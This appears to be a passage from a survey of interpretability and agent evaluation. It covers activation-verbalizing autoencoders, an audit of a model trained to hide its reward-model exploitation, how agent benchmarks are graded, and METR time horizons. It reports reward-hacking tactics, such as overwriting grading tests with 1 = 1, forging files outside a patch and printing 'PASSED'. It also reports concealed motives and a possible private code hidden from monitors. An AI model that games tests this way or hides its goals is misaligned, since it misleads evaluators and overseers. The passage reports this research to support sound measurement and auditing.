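Both models start as copies of the model under study, which can't at first interpret an activation given as input. The researchers so had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many text snippets, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor continued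 to train on the new descriptions.

The loss doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To check the finished versions for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely.

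Readable descriptions can still be wrong. For a passage about Korean history, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle. Invented details like this are common and usually fit the text's subject. Broad statements about a text's theme are right more often than names or supposed quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

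The rate of false claims stayed about the same through training, even as the reconstructions improved. This is the clearest sign that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these checks concern claims that a reader can verify against the input text, which isn't possible for a claim that a model was "considering" something.

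Opus 4.5 wrote the original summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read the text. If a description reads like a train of thought, that may be partly because the verbalizer learned to write that way.

### Editing a description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a couplet used by Lindsey and colleagues, which begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit.

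The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the line break, scaled by a chosen strength:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the difference and α is the strength. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. In the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement reliably produced "mouse" when the autoencoder operated on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The mixed results on Opus may therefore come partly from editing the wrong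 layer.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might just have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for a random odd number, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no numbers, so the effect must have come through the model's representation of the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

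Descriptions can also suggest causes that researchers then check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, which suggested that the word wasn't the cause. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They eventually found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

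Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same conversation, at a single layer, and found nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". The autoencoder does better on the champagne test, but in general it is more prone to inventing content, because its verbalizer is a full language model that can add inferences of its own, while the J-lens only multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. The J-lens also takes far less compute. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so it is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

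### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test of the autoencoders was an audit of a model that researchers had trained to hide a known behavior. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal it.

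Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as an agent and investigate the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models. Noticing a habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, did not count as success. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the model's activations that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

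Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the motive without access to the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned features, did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. When agents could only search the pretraining documents, a simple search usually found the invented study, and adding the natural language autoencoder did not help. The natural language autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

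It is less certain that the descriptions came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the invented study and could have drawn on that knowledge when given an activation about chocolate. However, an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, even though its verbalizer started with the same knowledge, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The source of the descriptions may matter little to an auditor, since the motive was real and the agent found it, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what the model was computing when it added the chocolate.

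## How a test of a tool-using agent is built and graded

Tests of agents mostly measure whether the agent finished a job, such as moving a customer to a different flight. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" without booking anything, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which here is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

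### One booking, from instruction to grade

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built one of the best-known tests of this kind, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline's rules forbid this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The test has seven parts:

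- **Instruction.** A hidden text describes the customer and what they want. A second language model plays the customer, so the agent learns these details only through conversation.
- **Tools.** The agent can call 13 functions. Six change the database, for example by cancelling a reservation, and seven do not, such as a flight search.
- **Starting state.** The database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
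- **Scaffold.** The software gives the model the airline's rules and passes its messages to the customer and its function calls to the database.
- **Stopping rule.** The run ends when the simulated customer produces a stop marker, when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or after 30 agent actions.
- **Final state.** This is the database as the agent leaves it.
- **Grader.** A program compares the final state with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

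The grader multiplies two scores, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one. The second score is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, such as a price the customer asked for. The agent can word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order, but each task must have only one correct final database. If the instruction didn't specify which card the customer prefers to pay with, for example, two different databases could be correct. Yao and colleagues therefore tried each instruction on a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the transcript and revised the instruction until they found no ambiguity.

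A fault in any of the seven parts can produce a wrong grade, as these invented examples show.

| Part | A capable agent can fail if | An incapable agent can pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It omits the customer's preferred card | It gives away the permitted solution |
| Tools | The flight search is down | The booking tool blocks every forbidden change |
| Starting state | An earlier run has filled the last seat | An earlier run has left the right booking in place |
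| Scaffold | It cuts the airline's rules from a long prompt | Its worked examples include this task |
| Stopping rule | The run ends before the grader starts | The run ends before the agent can do damage |
| Final state | Two bookings would suit the customer but the test accepts one | An unchanged database counts as correct |
| Grader | It accepts only one way of writing a price | It looks for a price anywhere in the reply, and the agent lists them all |

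*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that τ-bench's official few-shot scaffold, which shows the model sample conversations, included examples from the test itself. The researchers discovered this through an automated search of transcripts and discarded all the results from that scaffold.

A grader that checks only the final state can also pass an agent that broke the rules. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a correct change without asking the customer to confirm. Conversely, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's rules. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, though an airline might agree with the failing grade.

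### What different tests grade

The simplest tests of tool use involve a single function call. The model receives a request and a list of functions, and the grader checks whether the model calls the right one with valid arguments. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has moved from such tests towards whole tasks. A model that can write a perfect call to cancel a reservation may still be unable to judge whether the rules allow the cancellation, or what to do if the call returns an error.

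Conversation tests like τ-bench cover those decisions, but they differ in what they check. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox also checks for milestones and forbidden events. In AppWorld, the agent writes programs that operate everyday apps, and the grader checks for the requested change and for unintended ones.

SWE-bench tests software repair. The agent receives a description of a real bug or missing feature from a public project, along with the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else the tests cover.

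Web tests give the agent a browser, and desktop tests give it a whole computer. WebArena checks the page the agent has reached and, for tasks such as placing an order, whether the order exists in the site's database. OSWorld runs a script after each task to inspect files, settings, databases or parts of the screen.

### Code checks, model judges and people

Most of these graders are ordinary programs, which are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model can grade a wider range of answers and can judge, for example, whether an agent explained a refusal politely. But its verdict can vary between runs, and Anthropic recommends checking model judges against people. Human experts are the usual standard for both programs and language models, though they are slow and expensive.

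Two audits of the coding test SWE-Bench Pro show that experts and models don't always agree. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), engineers checked 200 tasks flagged mainly by language models and rejected the complaints about 45 of them. Auditing a test differs from grading an agent's work, but both require deciding which solutions a written instruction allows.

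A test can combine graders. For the booking, a program could check the database while a model judges whether the agent explained the rules correctly.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy test. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that an agent passes if and only if it completed the task.

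They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used tests, including SWE-bench, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The flaws could distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time could score 40%.

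In τ-bench's airline tasks, 38% of the requests are impossible under the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that returns only empty messages. That agent therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35%. This violates both conditions, because an agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules or telling the customer that the change isn't allowed. In WebArena, a model judge similarly accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

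SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid freelance programming, had a different flaw. It kept its grading tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could access. Without the password, the agent couldn't read the tests, but it could list their names and overwrite them. An agent that replaced each test with the statement 1 = 1 would score 100% without doing any of the work.

OSWorld's flaw lowered scores instead, and it shows that a valid test can become invalid after release even if nobody edits it. Some of OSWorld's tasks used live websites, and the grader checked for particular elements on their pages. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section stopped working, and one agent's measured success rate in that section was 28 percentage points too low.

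### When the grader doesn't run

Checking the tasks and the grading rule isn't enough if the software fails to apply the rule. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) documents such a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking run at Princeton. The leaderboard had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for τ-bench and a "Generalist" meant for many kinds of test. On the 41 tasks whose solutions involve reading or changing the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than the other scaffold.

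The cause was the stopping rule. The Generalist sent the customer one closing message and then exited. The grader ran only if the Generalist had transferred the customer to a human or the simulated customer answered that message with the stop marker, and the customer usually didn't. Only 51% of the Generalist's runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for the other scaffold, and the software recorded ungraded runs as failures. When Liu replayed the saved actions and graded them by the original rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

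The corrected comparison is fairer, but 43% is still a poor estimate of the share of customers the agent helped. Most of the gain came from tasks where an unchanged database counts as correct, so an agent can still pass them by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, but this gain is more convincing because all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change.

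Liu also found that the grader had written its own actions into 68% of the leaderboard's 2,334 airline records, which could mislead anyone trying to diagnose a failure from them. The maintainers confirmed these errors and posted warnings, but did not change the archived scores or records.

Updating a grader also carries risks. A correct fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. When Liu regraded four older telecom files with new software, a faulty check left out the simulated customer's tools, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software still reported these scores as results.

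### Where the leading tests stand

After OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, developers commonly reported their models' scores on its 500 tasks, which engineers had checked by hand. OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the full set). In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail.

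The test was also contaminated. GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference solution to one task when given a short hint, and every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce solutions or exact wording from some tasks. Contamination can hide a faulty test, because a model that has memorized the original fix can use a name it couldn't have got from the task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and on others a model might have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

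Dan and colleagues released a repaired version in October. They discarded 89 tasks and fixed 391 of the remaining 642. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. They also began grading each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Before that, a script could pass by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and some real agents passed by forging files outside their patch.

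Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Dan and colleagues argue that their test is still useful for comparing cheaper models and costs, and they selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The high scores may be partly due to memorization, because the original fixes were public before developers trained the models.

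Other leading tests have needed similar repairs. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's site, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty and directs readers to the other 26. Another Princeton page, *TAU-bench Airline*, states that the leaderboard has paused adding new models. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has corrected the older tasks and added tests of voice agents and of finding information. The developers of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, released a harder version 3.0 because many of the earlier tasks were saturated.

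### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. Two measures summarize the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

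If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵) and a 33% chance of succeeding every time (pass^5 = 0.8⁵). The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or unreliable, depending on which measure a developer reports.

The true value of p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from n runs of a task. If c of the runs succeed, the estimates are:

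pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on a task. There are 28 pairs of runs, of which 15 contain two successes and one contains two failures. So pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Evaluators average each figure over all tasks.

The average success rate isn't enough to calculate either measure. An agent that has an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 33%. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same average, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. In Yao and colleagues' original experiment, GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on average. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved a task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The measured figure was close to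 25%, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

Pass@k suits work where someone can recognize a good result and discard the others, such as when a programmer has reliable tests for a patch. It suits the booking task less well because a failed attempt may already have cancelled the customer's flight. A business that handles thousands of similar requests would care more about pass^k.

### Why a score belongs to a system

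The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On the public SWE-bench leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffolds. Scaffolds don't explain all of that gap, since repeated entries for the same model and scaffold also differed by a median of 5.4 points.

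Noise is a bigger problem in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 τ-bench retail tasks by up to 27 points, which is only four tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

Dan and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled comparison, with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 repaired tasks.

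| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made little difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, perhaps because both were already close to the maximum. Inkling was further from the maximum, and its scores differed by up to 7.5 points between scaffolds. The scaffold also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same score in both.

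Computing resources affect scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold but different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while loose limits favour agents that make good use of heavy tools. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between systems unless their setups are known to match.

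Statistical methods can partly separate the effects of model and scaffold, but they need results from many combinations of the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed nine tests from the Princeton leaderboard and found that many combinations were missing, because agent tests are expensive to run. Dan and colleagues therefore report each result for a system, meaning a model with a particular scaffold and reasoning setting. To reproduce a score, another group would also need to know the time and computing limits, the number of attempts and the version of the grader.

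## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

Scores of 60% on τ-bench and SWE-bench measure different things, and a saturated test can no longer separate strong models. The time horizon is an attempt at a common scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates soon became one of the best-known in the field. The method supports a narrower conclusion than that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which people who share the chart often suggest, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

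### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original procedure:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first set had 170, mostly in software. It contained 66 single steps of up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, and seven eight-hour tasks in machine-learning research.
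2. Time skilled people on them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. Run each agent about eight times on every task and mark each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, the pass mark represents human performance.
4. For each agent, fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
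5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it works out from examples how to convert data between formats, then writes a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, it tries to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

The baseliners, the people whose times set the scale, averaged about five years of relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

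The curve is a logistic function:

P(success) = σ( β · log₂(h / t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to finish the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the formula gives 50%.

A hypothetical agent might have a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An eight-hour task is one doubling past that horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(−0.6), or about 35%.

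| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, set the formula equal to 0.8 and solve for t:

0.6 · log₂(4 / t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386

log₂(4 / t) = 2.31

t = 4 / 2^2.31 ≈ 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes

By the same calculation, the agent would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

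An agent with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person four hours, so the horizon does not mean the agent can work reliably on its own for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user would learn more from knowing which of these groups a task belonged to than from knowing the horizon.

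### Horizons from 2019 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Over that period, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure them well. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

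In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

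| Model | Date | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public model, on the new tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours |

The rows come from different versions of the task set, which matters most when comparing the last two. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months on the same tasks, the best models would have reached about 70 hours by late November. Either the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, or the February estimate was too high, or both.

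Programs graded every task in METR's original set. The revision also added tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on the hard-to-score tasks too.

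### Few long tasks

A curve can show an agent's limit only if the data include failures as well as successes. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the data set a lower bound on its horizon but barely constrain the upper bound. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) discusses this problem with METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement extremely noisy.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The test set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable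 with the tasks it then had.

The original set has so few tasks at some lengths that their subject can also affect the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks lasting roughly two to four hours were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's measured horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at other software work. The article gives no evidence that any developer did this on purpose.

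Kwa and colleagues accept that individual models' horizons are uncertain but are more confident in the trend. A task set that happens to contain easy tasks will raise every model's horizon together without changing the growth rate. This is a good answer to random error in task selection, but it doesn't cover a skill that newer models have practised more than older ones, since that practice would raise only the later points on the chart.

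More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

### How long a task takes a person

The human times behind the single number on the chart are uncertain. For many tasks, METR has only a few successful attempts, and for some of the longest it has only an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. If every human time were off by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A task that some people fail is also probably harder than the average time of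 those who finished it suggests. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles all the horizons, which leaves the slope on a logarithmic chart the same.

An error that depends on task length is more serious. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where engineers had estimated how long the tasks would take instead of doing them. The doubling time came out at about 70 days, roughly half of what METR's own tasks gave for models from 2024. The engineers had underestimated the times for the easiest tasks the most, which made weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test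 for. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look too slow.

A task's measured length also depends on whom METR times. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* argues that the gap should shrink on longer jobs, since somebody who spends a month on a project has time to learn the code. It estimates that a month's work for an insider might take a newcomer two months, or six in a difficult field.

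Even perfectly measured human times might be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their estimates predicted success on data left out of the fit better than the standard estimates did. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time doesn't mean that capability is growing at a constant rate.

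*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting how long tasks take humans from how well models perform on them, to avoid a new timing study for each test. However, this makes the scale depend partly on the models it is used to measure.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite way to check the result. Much real work has none of these features. To test whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. The finding therefore gives more reason to expect shorter horizons in practice than to doubt the trend.

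Automatic scoring can also miss poor quality, such as when a patch passes every test but is hard to maintain. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects reviewed patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected about half of them. METR also reports that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI work inside the two companies. The extrapolation put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026, while the internal data suggested about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

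That comparison exaggerates the gap with METR, because the 26.7 hours is a projection from an index of other test scores, not a METR measurement. METR's figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon would be about five to seven hours. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anybody, an objection that Naam addresses. Still, five hours is 25 times as long as 12 minutes, and a difference that large is hard to explain by unclear requests alone.

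METR responds that its horizons were never meant to cover all work. Its follow-up studies found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A figure such as "a 27-hour horizon" therefore needs to be reported with the kind of task, just as a test score needs to be reported with the scaffold.

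### What a longer horizon says about reasoning

Better reasoning can let an agent finish longer tasks, but so can knowing more, giving up less easily or recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed GPT-4 and o1 runs and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4, 31 runs | o1, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
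| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The clearest change is that o1 seldom got stuck repeating itself. Faulty reasoning accounts for about the same share of failures in both columns, but this doesn't show that o1's reasoning hadn't improved, because o1 solved more tasks and its remaining failures were on harder ones. Kwa and colleagues attribute the progress to better logical reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes.

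METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. This resembles the step-accuracy formula from the puzzle experiments, except that agents can repair their errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the horizon includes an agent's recovery from its own errors during a run. An agent that makes many errors and fixes them could therefore have the same horizon as one that makes few.

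*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether failures occur at a constant rate for each minute a task takes a human. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives later METR estimates of about 20 minutes for the 80% horizon and 55 minutes for the 50% horizon. These fit a constant rate well, but the four-to-sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues first reported does not. Even a good fit would be weak evidence about the cause, because a mix of tasks that an agent always solves and tasks that it never solves can produce a similar curve.

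A model's knowledge can also lengthen its horizon. METR says agents are fast partly because they have less to look up. Suppose a contractor spends an hour reading the manual for an unfamiliar program and ten minutes fixing a bug in it. A model that remembers the manual only has to fix the bug, yet its success counts towards its horizon as a 70-minute task. The scaffold can lengthen the horizon too. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once and from what the system remembers between sessions. A scaffold that keeps good notes can let a model finish a long task even if the model can read only a little at a time.

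Separating these causes would take controlled comparisons. Researchers could give every model the relevant manuals, for example, and check whether the newer models still finish longer tasks. They could also start agents halfway through a task from the same error-free record, much as Sinha and colleagues did with running sums.

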